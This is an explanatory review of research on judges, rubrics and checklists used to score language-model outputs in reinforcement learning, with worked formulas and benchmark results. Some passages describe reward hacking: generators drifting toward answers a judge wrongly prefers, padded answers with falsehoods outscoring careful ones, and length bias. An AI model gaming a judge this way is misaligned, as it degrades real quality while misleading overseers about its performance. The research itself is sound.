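# Whether judging is reliably easier than producing when writing and research are graded by rubrics

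## What a checking advantage is and how it is measured

Large language models are programs that write text, and a good part of their training now uses reinforcement learning. The model answers a question, something scores the answer, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make high-scoring kinds of answers more likely. This method has gone furthest where the scoring is mechanical. For a maths problem with a known solution, a few lines of code can compare the model's final answer with the answer key. A short story has no answer key, because two good stories on the same subject may not share a sentence, and nobody could list all the good ones in advance. Research plans, long reports and most advice are open-ended in the same way. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026), citing a study of how people use ChatGPT, puts the open-ended share of real use at 56.4%.

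For such work, developers replace the answer key with a judge, which reads an answer and gives an opinion of it. The judge can be a person, but training requires so many judgments that it is usually a language model, sometimes a copy of the model being trained. The model that writes the answers is called the generator, or the policy during training. Many papers call the judge a "verifier", a term that overstates what an opinion can establish.

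A judge often works from a rubric, which is a list of criteria, usually with weights. A criterion might be whether a story has a clear plot structure, or whether a medical answer lists the side effects of the treatment it suggests. The judge marks each criterion as met or unmet, and the weighted total is the score. A pairwise judge reads two answers to the same prompt and reports which is better, without scoring either. It may or may not be given a rubric.

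Either kind of verdict can be used for training. In GRPO, a common method, the generator writes a group of answers to one prompt, say eight, and the procedure compares each answer's reward with the group average. Training then makes answers above the average more likely and answers below it less likely. With a pairwise judge, the reward can be the share of the other answers that an answer beats. An answer that beats five of the other seven gets a reward of 5/7, or 0.71, against a group average of 0.5. Only differences between answers to the same prompt affect training, so a judge that can identify hard prompts but cannot rank the answers to any one of them provides no useful training signal.

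The arrangement rests on the assumption that a judge can tell good work from bad better than the generator can produce good work. When the judge and the generator are the same model, it seems unclear where this advantage would come from, and it needs a definition that an experiment can test.

### The definition

Motwani and colleagues give a convenient one. Suppose every answer has a quality, a number between 0 and 1. Take the average quality of a single answer from the generator. Then let the generator write N answers to the same prompt, let the judge keep the one it ranks highest (best-of-N selection), and take the average quality of the answers it keeps. The checking advantage is the difference:

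checking advantage = expected quality of the judge's pick from N answers − expected quality of one answer

Papers call a checking advantage the generation-verification gap. The comparison is with the generator's average answer, not its best, because the judge can only choose among answers the generator has already written.

*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) illustrates the definition with four answers to a prompt, whose qualities are 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. A perfect judge picks the 0.90 answer. Picking at random yields about 0.74 on average, so a judge can add at most about 0.16 on this prompt. A judge that gives all four answers the same high mark adds nothing, even if the mark is reasonable.

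Landesberg then measured how much of the possible improvement a real judge captures. GPT-5 scored four candidate answers to each of 5,000 prompts on a scale from 0 to 100. Its scores correlated with the reference scores at 0.47, which many teams would accept as evidence of a usable judge, yet its picks captured only 21% of the gain from perfect selection. Much of the correlation came from the judge's ability to distinguish prompts where all the answers were good from prompts where they were poor. Among answers to the same prompt, the correlation fell to 0.27. Correlation with a trusted score is therefore a poor substitute for measuring the checking advantage directly.

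The definition also doesn't specify how to measure quality, which nobody observes directly. Each study therefore uses a substitute, called its reference standard, such as an answer key, expert opinion, readers' votes or a stronger model's score. The choice of standard hardly matters for maths, but much of the dispute about stories and research plans depends on it.

### Recognising and searching

The usual argument for expecting an advantage is that producing a text requires search. A generator has to find a good answer among an enormous number of possible texts while satisfying many constraints, whereas a judge has to reach a single verdict on one text. Motwani and colleagues add that the difference is larger for creative work, because a story should be new as well as good, which pushes the writer away from the familiar solutions that are easiest to reach. Everyday experience also suggests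 an advantage, since many people who can tell a good novel from a bad one could not write a novel themselves.

The P versus NP question is a famous version of this idea in computer science. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning time that grows moderately with the size of the problem. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. Most specialists believe that the two classes differ, which would mean that some problems have solutions that are easy to check but hard to find. Any checker can also be used to generate solutions, by proposing candidates and testing each in turn. As Motwani and colleagues observe, the gap between checking and generating is therefore the work of searching, and P versus NP is the question of whether that work can in general be avoided.

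The check in an NP problem is exact, so this does not carry over directly to stories and research plans. A filled-in Sudoku grid either obeys the rules or breaks them, and a program that searches a million grids is no more likely to accept a false solution than one that searches ten. A judge of fiction has only an approximate opinion, so selecting with it raises expected quality at best and guarantees nothing about the story selected. Searching longer can even make the result worse, because a million stories will include some with flaws the judge misses, and the judge may rank those highest. The theory also describes problems rather than particular checkers, so the fact that a short program can check a Sudoku does not mean that a given language model can.

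The search argument also depends on a judge being able to see how good a candidate is by reading it. That is plausible for a sentence and fairly plausible for a story. But reading a research proposal doesn't settle whether the experiment will work, and the surest way to check may be to run it, which can take more work than writing the proposal did.

Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, distinguish a factual gap (recognising a fact against recalling it), a computational gap (as in Sudoku) and an aesthetic gap, where a model may prefer a stronger model's prose to its own without being able to match it. They note that outputs in the aesthetic case are hard to measure objectively. Fiction belongs to the aesthetic case, while research plans seem to involve all three gaps.

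Skill at judging also does not extend to every task that looks like judging. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, showed models a short list of words and a rule, such as "contains a double letter". Qwen2.5 models scored between 0.60 and 0.77 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both omissions and false inclusions, when asked about one word at a time. They scored between 0.26 and 0.48 when asked to list every word that satisfied the rule, mainly because they left words out. These models answered without reasoning first, and reasoning closed the gap on this task for GPT-5.1. On programming problems, where the specification was prose and there was no short rule to restate, several models judged single programs well but wrote test suites that accepted only 19% to 42% of the correct ones. So a model that applies a rubric competently may still write a poor one,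 which matters when the same model does both.

### Where experiments found the gap, and where they did not

The measured gap goes back to *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which tested whether a model can improve by checking its own answers. The study used base models, which lack the later training that turns them into assistants, from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families. For each question, a model wrote 128 answers and then checked each one. One version of the check used the probability that the model assigned to the word "Correct". In another, the model reasoned in writing and gave a mark out of ten, and in a third it compared answers in a knockout tournament. The researchers discarded the answers that failed the check and compared the accuracy of the remaining answers with that of the whole batch. This generalises picking the best of N, since the filter may keep more than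 one answer.

They took this measurement before any training on the survivors. When they then trained the 7- and 14-billion-parameter Qwen-1.5 models, accuracy rose by more than the gap could explain, because the models had learned to put their answers in the required format. Comparing only the scores before and after training would have led them to attribute this extra gain to better checking.

On two collections of maths problems, the larger models did show a gap. Song and colleagues also calculated a relative gap, which divides the gain by the room left for improvement. With some checking methods, it grew steadily with the amount of computation used in the model's original training. When they paired different models, a stronger judge widened the gap and a stronger generator narrowed it, presumably because a strong generator's remaining mistakes are harder to spot. A fixed judge therefore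 becomes less useful in training as the model it grades improves.

The smallest models and Llama-2 7B were exceptions, with no gap or a negative one under nearly every method of checking, although they solved some of the problems. Checking also made little difference on trivia questions. Qwen-2 72B answered 41% of them correctly, but filtering its answers by its own verdicts changed accuracy by less than one percentage point, and the smaller Qwen-2 models did no better. Song and colleagues reasoned that checking adds little because a model either has the fact or lacks it.

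On small four-by-four Sudoku puzzles, only the largest models had a checking advantage, which was surprising because theory predicts a large one. Qwen-2 72B solved about 9% of the puzzles and gained another 17 percentage points from checking its own answers, while the smaller models in the family gained essentially nothing. Checking a grid is simple, but it still takes some reasoning, and the small models could not do it reliably. Song and colleagues suspect that the training data included worked examples of checking maths but few of checking Sudoku. If so, the size of the advantage depends on the judge's training as well as on the task.

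Davidson and colleagues have since qualified the result on trivia. They taught eight open models invented facts and tested recall and recognition throughout training. The models always recognized the facts before they could recall them, but with enough exposure recall usually caught up. Commercial models also show a gap between recall and recognition. GPT 5.4 correctly recalled the final scores of basketball games from around 2013 half the time, but it accepted a correct score 80% of the time and rejected a wrong one 88% of the time. The two studies do not quite contradict each other, because Davidson and colleagues gave the model a candidate answer to accept or reject, whereas Song and colleagues had it choose among its own guesses, which does not help when none of them is right.

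In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) proposed the gap as an explanation for why reinforcement learning works as well as it does. They studied training on human preferences, where the data are pairs of answers labelled with the one people preferred. A developer can adjust the generator directly so that preferred answers become more likely, or can first train a judge (a reward model) on the pairs and then train the generator against that judge. The second method adds no information, since the judge learns only from the pairs, and it may lose some. Swamy and colleagues proved that both methods produce the same generator under idealised conditions, with judge and generator ranging over equivalent sets of functions and with perfect optimisation. Yet in practice training through a judge works better, including in their own experiments on summarising text, where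 they held the data, the starting model and the optimisation method fixed.

Of the several explanations they tested, they found the least evidence against the idea that judging summaries is simpler to learn than writing them, so a judge can be learned more accurately from the same data. Under this explanation, training against the judge limits the search to generators that some simple judge would rate best, a far smaller set than all possible generators. In support, they found that a judge much smaller than the generator picked summaries about as well as one of equal size, and that a larger judge brought no visible improvement.

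If the explanation is right, the benefit should vanish wherever judging is no simpler than writing. Swamy and colleagues tested this in two ways. First they cut the summaries down to two words, and the detour added at most about one percentage point to its summaries' win rate against the alternative. Then they replaced the preferences with ROUGE-L, a score that counts how many words of a human-written reference summary turn up in the same order. To predict that score, a judge must in effect know the reference summary, and a writer who knew it could copy it out. The detour added nothing in this test. Both results fit the prediction, which is decent evidence for one task. The evidence is indirect, though, because the explanation depends on judging being easier to learn than writing, and Swamy and colleagues inferred that difference without measuring the quality of a judge's picks against human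 readers. GPT-4o judged the summaries in the main experiments and the two-word test, although online training also won on a measure that did not use GPT-4o.

### Two draws and an imperfect judge

How large an advantage should one expect? The simplest case allows an exact answer. Let the quality of a generator's answers to a prompt follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with standard deviation s, and draw two answers independently. The difference between them is also normal, with standard deviation √2 × s, and its average size regardless of sign is 2s/√π, or 1.128s. The better of the two therefore lies on average half of that, 0.564s, above the generator's mean, and the worse one lies 0.564s below it. A judge that picks the better answer with probability p, whatever the size of the difference, gains

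p × 0.564s − (1 − p) × 0.564s = (2p − 1) × 0.564s

The gain is 0.11s at p = 0.60 and 0.30s at p = 0.77. If a generator's stories have scores with a standard deviation of 10 points on a 100-point scale, the weaker judge adds about one point, the stronger judge about three, and a perfect judge between five and six. The gain from a perfect judge grows slowly with more draws, from 1.03s with four to 1.77s with sixteen.

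Motwani and colleagues prove a general version that doesn't assume a bell curve. The gain from choosing between two draws equals the average difference in quality between them multiplied by the judge's skill. Skill is how far the judge's accuracy exceeds one half, with each comparison weighted by the difference in quality. The weighting matters because a real judge's p varies from pair to pair. In Landesberg's data, GPT-5 as a pairwise judge was right on 66% of the pairs with a small difference in quality and 94% of those with a large one. If these two figures held for the smaller and larger halves of the differences in the bell-curve example, the judge's average accuracy would be 80%. The formula for a constant p would then give a gain of 0.34s, but the true gain would be 0.43s, because most of the judge's mistakes would be on pairs that differ little in quality. A judge that is reliable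 on small differences but sometimes prefers a fluent, empty answer to a much better one gains less than its accuracy suggests, and can do worse than choosing at random.

Accuracy on pairs also doesn't show how accurate a judge will be on larger sets. *Time to REFLECT* (2026), a test of judges for research agents, found that judges picked out the sound piece of work less often from a set with four to seven flawed alternatives than when they compared it with one alternative at a time. Some of that drop is expected because there are more wrong choices available. Picking a close second also sacrifices little quality. Still, the drop is a reason to measure the advantage at the N one plans to use.

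Under this formula, any judge better than a coin toss shows some advantage, provided the answers differ in quality. The size of the advantage and the source of the reference standard therefore matter more than whether an advantage exists. Song and colleagues used answer keys, while Motwani and colleagues, who test their definition on fiction, used a standard supplied by GPT-5.2. The more a judge resembles a standard of that kind, the less informative the measured advantage is. If both rate long answers higher, for example, picking the longer answer raises the measured quality, and the experiment shows an advantage that no reader would notice.

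A checking advantage may not last once it is used for training. Motwani and colleagues show that one very small step of idealised training on a pairwise judge's verdicts improves average quality in proportion to the current gap. The next step depends on the gap that remains. Under the formula, the gap can disappear because the generator's answers grow alike, which shrinks s, or because the judge can no longer separate them, which lowers p to one half. The generator may also drift towards answers that the judge wrongly prefers, which pushes p below one half. Training then makes the work worse while the score keeps rising, which is known as reward hacking. In Song and colleagues' experiments on maths, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds of self-training, at about the same pace for small and large models, and the answers became less varied.

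### What human disagreement allows

When the reference standard is human opinion, the humans disagree, and this limits what any measurement can show. Suppose that for each pair of answers there is an underlying verdict, and that two readers, equally reliable and independent of each other, each match it with probability a. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

rate of agreement = a² + (1 − a)²

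If two readers agree 77% of the time, a is about 0.87. Each reader matches the underlying verdict more often than the two match each other, because a mistake by either one can cause a disagreement. A flawless judge would also score about 87% against a single reader's labels. A judge that scored higher would have to be predicting that reader's mistakes.

A good enough model could therefore exceed the rate at which two people agree, since that rate is the score a second reader of the same reliability would get. Noisy labels also make a mediocre judge look slightly worse than it is. On the same assumptions, a judge that matches one reader's labels 60% of the time matches the underlying verdict about 64% of the time. In the formula for two draws, p is accuracy against the underlying verdict, so a reader of this kind would gain about 0.41s by choosing between two drafts. The figure of 0.30s applies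 to a judge that matches the underlying verdict 77% of the time.

The 77% is an estimate from *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), a benchmark of researchers' preferences between research proposals, but the researchers fit the assumptions only loosely. The labels came from researchers who had declared strong confidence and given the two proposals clearly different scores, while the opinions compared with those labels were not filtered this way. Baig and colleagues also often had to combine one person's score for one proposal with another person's score for the other. For 50 of the 92 pairs, a single other researcher had scored both proposals. Agreement on those pairs was 83%, for which the same calculation gives 91% instead of 87%.

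Independence is the assumption most likely to fail. Readers from one field share teachers and fashions, and two people who are both misled by confident prose will agree on the wrong verdict, which makes each look more reliable than they are. For fiction, it is doubtful that an underlying verdict exists. Two readers who disagree about a story may both have read it well, and in that case the 87% describes how often one reader agrees with the typical reader.

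## How a rubric produces a score and how accurately models apply it

The formula for two draws reduces a judge to one number, the probability that it picks the better answer. A judge with a rubric arrives at its pick through many small verdicts, one for each criterion. A person or a model writes the criteria and weights for each prompt before training starts, and a line of code turns the judge's verdicts into a score:

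score = total weight of the criteria met ÷ total weight of all the criteria

The division keeps every score between 0 and 1, so a long rubric counts no more than a short one. GRPO then uses the score as the answer's reward.

Penalties can push a score above 1. Suppose a rubric gives 5, 3 and 2 points for three things an answer should contain and takes away 4 for a false claim. If the formula includes the −4 in the total weight, the total is 6 and a perfect answer scores 10/6. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, avoid this by rewording the penalty as a positive criterion, "the answer avoids the false claim", which earns 4 points when met. The total weight is then 14.

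A careful answer that makes no false claim but leaves out the 3-point item scores 5 + 2 + 4 = 11 out of 14, or 0.79. A padded answer that covers all three items but also contains the falsehood scores 10/14, or 0.71. If the judge overlooks the falsehood, the padded answer scores 14/14, and training moves the generator towards padding. A judge that catches the falsehood with probability d, and makes no other mistakes, gives the padded answer (14 − 4d)/14 on average. That is below the careful answer's 11/14 only if d is above 0.75, so a judge that catches two falsehoods in three would still give the padded answer the higher average reward.

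HealthBench, a medical benchmark with checklists written by physicians, uses a different convention, which *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) shows in code. HealthBench subtracts the penalty from the points earned, divides by the positive points only, and raises any negative result to 0. The two answers then score 7/10 and 6/10. The two conventions rank answers to a given prompt in the same order, except where HealthBench raises negative scores to 0. An empty answer scores 4/14 under the first convention, because it makes no false claims, and 0 under HealthBench's.

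### Rubrics as rewards

Gunjal and colleagues at the data company Scale AI trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on about 20,000 medical prompts and, separately, about 20,000 science prompts. Stronger OpenAI models wrote the rubrics from reference answers, with an average of 7.5 criteria per prompt. One medical prompt asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a man with severe acidosis. The two essential criteria in its rubric are that the answer applies the right formula and recommends about 150 mEq over the first four hours. Lesser criteria cover the working and the explanation. Qwen2.5-7B wrote 16 answers to each prompt, and GPT-4o-mini judged them.

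The experiments compared several ways of turning the criteria into a reward. In explicit aggregation, the judge marks each criterion and a formula combines the marks, with weights of 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for avoiding a pitfall. In implicit aggregation, the judge reads the whole rubric, weighs the criteria itself and gives the answer one mark from 1 to 10. Another version applied the same four general criteria, such as conciseness, to every prompt. For comparison, some policies were trained on marks out of ten from a judge that had no rubric, with or without the reference answer.

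Implicit aggregation did best overall. Compared with plain marks out of ten, it raised the HealthBench score by up to 31% in relative terms and accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, by up to 7%. Its lead over marks given with a reference answer was small, and the four general criteria did poorly. GPT-4o-mini also graded the HealthBench answers, so part of the HealthBench gain may come from learning what that judge accepts. GPQA-Diamond has an answer key, so its results don't have this problem.

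The best version did not have the judge mark each criterion separately, which counts a little against the checklist idea. The benefit seems to come mostly from telling the judge what to look for. Further runs on HealthBench prompts are consistent with this. Policies trained with rubrics written from reference answers scored 35.9%, against 32.0% when the rubric writer had no reference answer and 23.9% with plain marks instead of a rubric. In another comparison, policies trained with the full rubrics scored 37.2%. Keeping only the essential criteria lowered the score to 34.9%, removing the importance labels raised it to 38.8%, and removing the pitfall criteria changed nothing.

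Gunjal and colleagues suspect that a model writing a rubric cannot easily predict the mistakes in answers. Careless wording may also have contributed. The pitfall criterion in the acidosis rubric describes a fault (the answer "does not mention the risks" of overcorrection), while the one in a chemistry rubric describes a requirement (the answer "must not incorrectly assume" something). Both have a weight of −1, so a judge that applied them literally would subtract a point from a chemistry answer for avoiding the mistake.

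### Why separate criteria should make judging easier

A rubric replaces the vague question of whether an answer is good with specific ones, such as whether it states a drug's dose, which a judge can check by finding a sentence. The judge also doesn't have to decide how much a missing side effect should count against a clear explanation, because the rubric's weights are already set. When a rubric has many items, the judge's mistakes in opposite directions partly cancel.

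A judge's errors on individual criteria only partly cancel when the scores are added. Suppose a rubric has 20 equally weighted criteria, one answer truly meets two more of them than another, and the judge gets each criterion wrong 10% of the time, independently. On average, the better answer's measured lead shrinks from 2 criteria to 1.6, with a standard deviation of √(40 × 0.1 × 0.9), or about 1.9. The judge will rank the worse answer higher about one time in five. Halving the error rate lowers this to about one in ten. If the true lead is five criteria, a judge with the original 10% error rate gets the order wrong only about 2% of the time. Small leads matter most in training because answers from one generator to the same prompt are often similar.

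Several experiments have tested whether a rubric improves a judge's overall verdict. In *iRULER* (2026), a model's total score for an essay agreed better with two writing tutors when it had a rubric (0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement) than when it did not (0.76). Its scores on single criteria agreed less well (0.53 to 0.73), perhaps because some mistakes cancel in the total. The tutors had also scored by criteria, so some of the improvement may only mean that they and the model were counting the same things. *RAVEL* (2026) compared a judge's choices between pieces of writing with ratings by 36 people with backgrounds in writing. The rubric and the list of desired traits improved the judge's accuracy by 11% to 13.5%, but a good reference text improved it by 36% on one task.

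Gunjal and colleagues had model judges compare clinician-approved answers with versions that a model had deliberately made worse. Rubrics helped judges of every size, but helped small ones most. Rubrics written from reference answers had an advantage in this test, presumably because the reference was the answer the judge was supposed to prefer. Rubrics written without reference answers also beat scoring without a rubric, but by a smaller margin.

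The benefit of splitting partly depends on asking about one criterion at a time. *RubricEval* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested this on instructions of the kind people give chatbots. GPT-4.1 reached 82% balanced accuracy when it judged each criterion in a separate call, and 70% when it judged the whole list at once. Balanced accuracy is the average of the judge's accuracy on met and on unmet criteria, so guessing scores 50%. Separate calls take more computation, since the judge has to reread the answer for every criterion.

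### How often a judge marks a criterion correctly

Research reports and records of coding agents' work are much longer than chatbot answers, and the evidence for one criterion may be scattered throughout a report or record. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, built the benchmark RuVerBench to test judges on such material. Each of its 2,458 items pairs one output with one criterion. In 1,615 items the output is a research report, averaging about 7,000 tokens (word fragments), and in the other 843 it is a step-by-step record of a coding agent, averaging about 49,000. Two groups of people independently labelled every item and agreed on 90.4%. The researchers settled the rest by going back to the evidence.

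Of 18 models tested in spring 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was the best judge of research reports, with a balanced accuracy of 94.7% against the final labels. Human annotators averaged 94.5%. On coding records, the best model was GPT-5.4 at 89.4%. Humans averaged 90.5%, with the researchers' internal group at 86.2% and the hired annotators at 94.8%. The comparison slightly favours the humans, because their own labels became the final ones wherever the two groups agreed. In *SLR-Eval* (2026), which tests models on designing software specifications, a model judge agreed with a human reviewer on 89.9% of criteria, about as often as two human reviewers agreed with each other (89.6%).

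On criteria with a definite answer, a strong model is about as accurate as one careful person. Weaker models are less dependable. GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model, scored 85.6% on reports but 72.3% on coding records, and Llama-3.1-8B was close to guessing on reports. Putting four or five criteria into one call lowered the score of every judge tested on coding records, often by more than ten points, but had a small and mixed effect on reports.

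Asking the same judge several times and taking the majority verdict helps a little, mostly within the first three to five votes. Repeated voting cannot correct a mistake the judge makes consistently. In coding, GPT-OSS-120B was wrong more often than right on about a fifth of the criteria, and on those its accuracy fell from 10.5% with one vote to zero with nine. Combining different models looks more promising, because Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 made largely different mistakes. Their errors overlapped by an average of only 16% on reports and 21% on coding. The benefit may still be modest, since in *SLR-Eval* the majority of nine model judgments agreed with the human reviewers only about one percentage point more often than a single judgment did.

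### Which criteria go wrong

Overall, the judges in RuVerBench made more errors on criteria about a report's facts and logic than on criteria about its format and numbers. GPT-5.4 scored 95.1% on format and 86.4% on logic, although Gemini, the best judge, did equally well on both. In coding, the judges were weakest on criteria about tool use and compliance with project rules, which they can check only by following the agent's actions through the whole record.

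Peng and colleagues found two recurring mistakes. Sometimes a judge marks a requirement as met when the answer satisfies only part of it. One criterion required all the information in a report to fall between 2019 and 2023, and Gemini marked it as met because the report stated that time frame, missing older evidence further down. At other times a judge adds its own requirement. Claude Opus 4.7 failed an answer that described the right software filter because the answer did not call the filter a necessary measure. The first mistake is more worrying for training, since it lets a generator earn points by mentioning a topic without addressing it.

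Pan and colleagues found that judges were weakest at deciding whether an answer kept to its topic, format or assigned persona, met a general standard of quality, or completed the task. They had discarded every criterion on which four judges agreed at first reading, which would have removed most routine format checks and left the disputed ones. This may explain why their format result seems to contradict RuVerBench. It also helps explain why GPT-4o scored only 56% on the harder part of their benchmark.

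RuVerBench also leaves out criteria that call for subjective preference, because Peng and colleagues could not label them reproducibly. This omission matters more for writing. Studies that kept such criteria found lower agreement. In *Beyond One Path* (2026), a judge and human annotators compared pairs of problem-solving attempts. They ordered the pairs the same way 90% of the time when judging whether an idea was grounded in the situation, and 77% of the time when judging originality. In *From Program Slices to Causal Clarity* (2026), a small study of explanations for software failures, model judges passed about 90% of the explanations as brief enough, while people passed 58%.

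*R²-Write* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) did include stories. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the rubrics, which were meant for training a model to revise its own drafts. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 then scored 50 pieces of creative writing and 50 reports. Three experts reviewed the scores together with the models' reasons, and endorsed 89.3% of the creative writing evaluations and 91.3% of the report evaluations.

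These figures are similar to RuVerBench's but are weaker evidence. The experts saw the judge's score before forming their own, and someone who has just read a fluent argument for a 7 out of 10 may accept that score even if they would have given a 5 on their own. They also accepted or rejected whole evaluations, so a mistake on one criterion could pass unnoticed. Liu and colleagues also report that the three judges gave similar average scores for general quality, between 7.05 and 7.35 out of ten, but judges with identical averages can rank the stories in opposite orders.

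Models can agree with each other and still disagree with people. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) compared five model judges with three people on questions about culture. On a rubric for task quality, agreement between the models and the people was 88% as high as agreement among the people. On two rubrics that were more subjective, it was 58% and 66% as high.

### Whether the criteria add up to quality

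All these figures measure whether a judge marks a criterion as a careful person would. That person would use the same rubric, with the same omissions and weights, so even perfect agreement would not show that the higher-scoring answer is better.

With the acidosis rubric, a judge can apply every criterion correctly and still give an invalid answer a high score. Gunjal and colleagues told the model that wrote the rubric that an answer missing an essential criterion is invalid. Yet under the weights for explicit aggregation, an answer that recommends the wrong dose and gets everything else right scores 4.3 out of 5.3, or 81%, because a weighted sum allows good explanation to make up for a bad prescription.

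*When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (2026) reports a similar result from readers who applied a Korean writing rubric with 16 criteria. The models' essays scored higher overall, and two formal criteria, spelling and suitable register, accounted for 45% of the net difference. The students scored higher on creativity of content, but the readers agreed poorly on that criterion, so the criteria that people could apply consistently also had a large effect on the total.

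In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured how much of people's preferences a list of criteria can capture. They gathered 2.8 million texts with known outcomes, such as stories that readers upvoted and papers that conferences accepted. For each task, algorithms searched for criteria that predicted the outcome, a language model scored the texts on them, and a trained model combined the scores. A second model trained on the same outcomes could also read the texts.

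On a Reddit forum for short fiction, eight criteria ranked a more popular story above a less popular one 61% of the time. With 144 criteria, accuracy was about 67% and had almost stopped rising. A model that read the stories themselves reached 79%. It might have learned features that affect votes but not merit, such as the time of posting, but correcting for many such features lowered its accuracy only towards 73%. Spangher and colleagues estimate that criteria account for 57% to 66% of the preference that can be predicted on this task. Better instructions for the judge, larger judge models and other ways of combining the criteria did not bring the criteria up to the accuracy of the model that read the stories.

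One example suggests what the criteria miss. Two models ranked 22 stories about a necromancer. The model that used only criteria ranked a scene between a master and an apprentice first, which had full marks for escalation and payoff and none for voice. The model that read the text ranked a first-person account with the opposite scores first. Each model placed the other's top choice around tenth. Voice was one of the criteria, so the rankings differed partly because the models gave it different weight. Readers didn't vote on these stories, but they did vote on others that people had written for the forum. When the two models chose different stories written for the same prompt, the readers' favourite was the text-reading model's choice about 1.5 times as often as it was the other model's.

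The shortfall also depends on whose preference the rubric is meant to capture. For curated best-of lists of fiction, the criteria did as well as the model that read the text. For academic papers, they accounted for 64% of what could be predicted about prizes, 61% about acceptance and 58% about citations.

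## What an expert checklist tells the judge that the author does not know

Spangher and colleagues' criteria came from algorithms that searched for whatever predicted votes or acceptance. An expert checklist, which someone with professional knowledge has written or approved, can help a judge differently, by including a requirement that neither the generator nor the judge would have thought of.

Suppose a physician knows that any answer about a certain drug should warn against drinking alcohol. The generator includes the warning in three answers out of ten, more or less by chance. A judge that is a copy of the generator lacks the physician's knowledge. If its scores are unrelated to the warning, the answer it ranks highest out of eight will include the warning 30% of the time. With the physician's checklist, the same judge only has to check whether each answer contains the warning. At least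 one of the eight will contain it 94% of the time (1 − 0.7⁸), and a judge that gives this criterion priority will pick such an answer.

The checklist gives the judge information without making it more discerning, so the judge has this advantage only on prompts for which someone has written a checklist. Whether the advantage helps training also depends on what the generator already writes. If the generator never mentions alcohol, all eight answers fail that criterion, so GRPO has no difference in scores to learn from and training cannot teach the warning. The judge also loses its advantage if the generator sees the checklist, because the generator can then simply include the warning.

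Zhou, Arnold and colleagues (2025), in *Graders should cheat*, call such material privileged information. It can be a reference answer, a guideline for one prompt or a set of search results. They tested it on RewardBench, where a judge must pick the answer that people preferred. Guidelines raised the accuracy of Gemini 1.5 Pro from 88.1% to 94.4%, and of the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash from 82.1% to 88.0%. Part of this gain may come from guidelines that reflect how the benchmark was labelled, because a model derived some of them from answers with known ratings. On questions about images, reference answers helped the model judges most. Human graders also improved with privileged information, which suggests that they too had lacked information and not just skill.

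### Checklists written by people

*ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the model judge on HealthBench, the medical benchmark with physicians' checklists, agrees with human experts at a macro F1 of 0.709. Macro F1 averages the F1 scores for each possible verdict, so a judge can't score well by marking nearly everything as met.

Sharma and colleagues built a similar benchmark for deep research agents, which are systems that search the web and write long reports. It has 101 prompts in nine areas, from technical documentation to consumer questions, and 2,593 criteria, 20 to 43 per prompt. One person drafted each prompt and its criteria, a second reviewed them until both were satisfied, and a third made a final independent check. No model wrote or suggested any criterion. The work took more than 2,800 hours, or about 28 hours per prompt.

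The contributors were experts only in a loose sense. They had strong backgrounds in science or engineering, had experience designing tasks, and chose areas they knew, but they were not specialists in each topic. Their lists are closer to what a well-informed reader would expect than to what a practising professional would.

Many criteria cover things that the prompt does not request. For example, a request to explain a medical treatment also implicitly calls for its side effects or costs. Sharma and colleagues tested three commercial agents and found that about half of their failures involved either these unstated requirements or connecting information from several sources. The best agent earned 67.7% of the available points. The agents rarely failed on clarity or on facts that the prompt explicitly requested, so the checklists were most useful where the prompt gave the least guidance.

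A judge still has to interpret even a good checklist. Nine people marked 303 reports, and three model judges agreed with them at a macro F1 of 0.72 to 0.76 when the only verdicts were met and unmet. Allowing a third verdict, "partially satisfied", lowered agreement to between 0.53 and 0.57. Adding a short example to each criterion raised agreement by roughly one to four points.

### Checklists against reward models

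*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (Viswanathan et al., 2025) makes the most direct comparison of checklists with other judges. A language model, Qwen2.5-72B, wrote the checklists. For each of 130,000 instructions from real users, it read several answers by smaller models, listed the ways an answer could fail, and weighted each criterion.

The model being trained, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, wrote two answers to each instruction. Qwen2.5-72B then scored both on every criterion, and a short program also checked criteria such as whether a required word appeared. Training made the higher-scoring answer of each pair more likely. In other runs, the scores came from two reward models trained on preferences, Skywork and ArmoRM, or from Qwen2.5-72B without a checklist.

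| Benchmark | Before training | Checklist | Same judge, no checklist | Skywork | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (whole prompts, lenient scoring) | 75.0 | 77.3 | 73.0 | 75.8 | 73.8 |
| FollowBench (all constraints met) | 71.4 | 75.3 | 70.3 | 69.5 | 70.4 |
| InFoBench | 78.1 | 84.1 | 76.1 | 82.0 | 83.5 |
| Arena-Hard | 51.3 | 54.6 | 51.0 | 55.1 | 50.8 |
| AlpacaEval | 33.5 | 36.2 | 28.8 | 44.8 | 37.6 |

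Of the methods in the table, only training with checklists improved the policy on all five benchmarks. The title still overstates this result. IFEval, FollowBench and InFoBench count how many stated constraints an answer satisfies, which is close to what a checklist rewards. Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval measure how often an answer to a general request beats another model's answer, and Skywork did better than the checklists on both, by a wide margin on AlpacaEval. Under IFEval's strict scoring, the checklists barely changed the score, from 72.5 to 72.6, although Skywork lowered it to 68.0.

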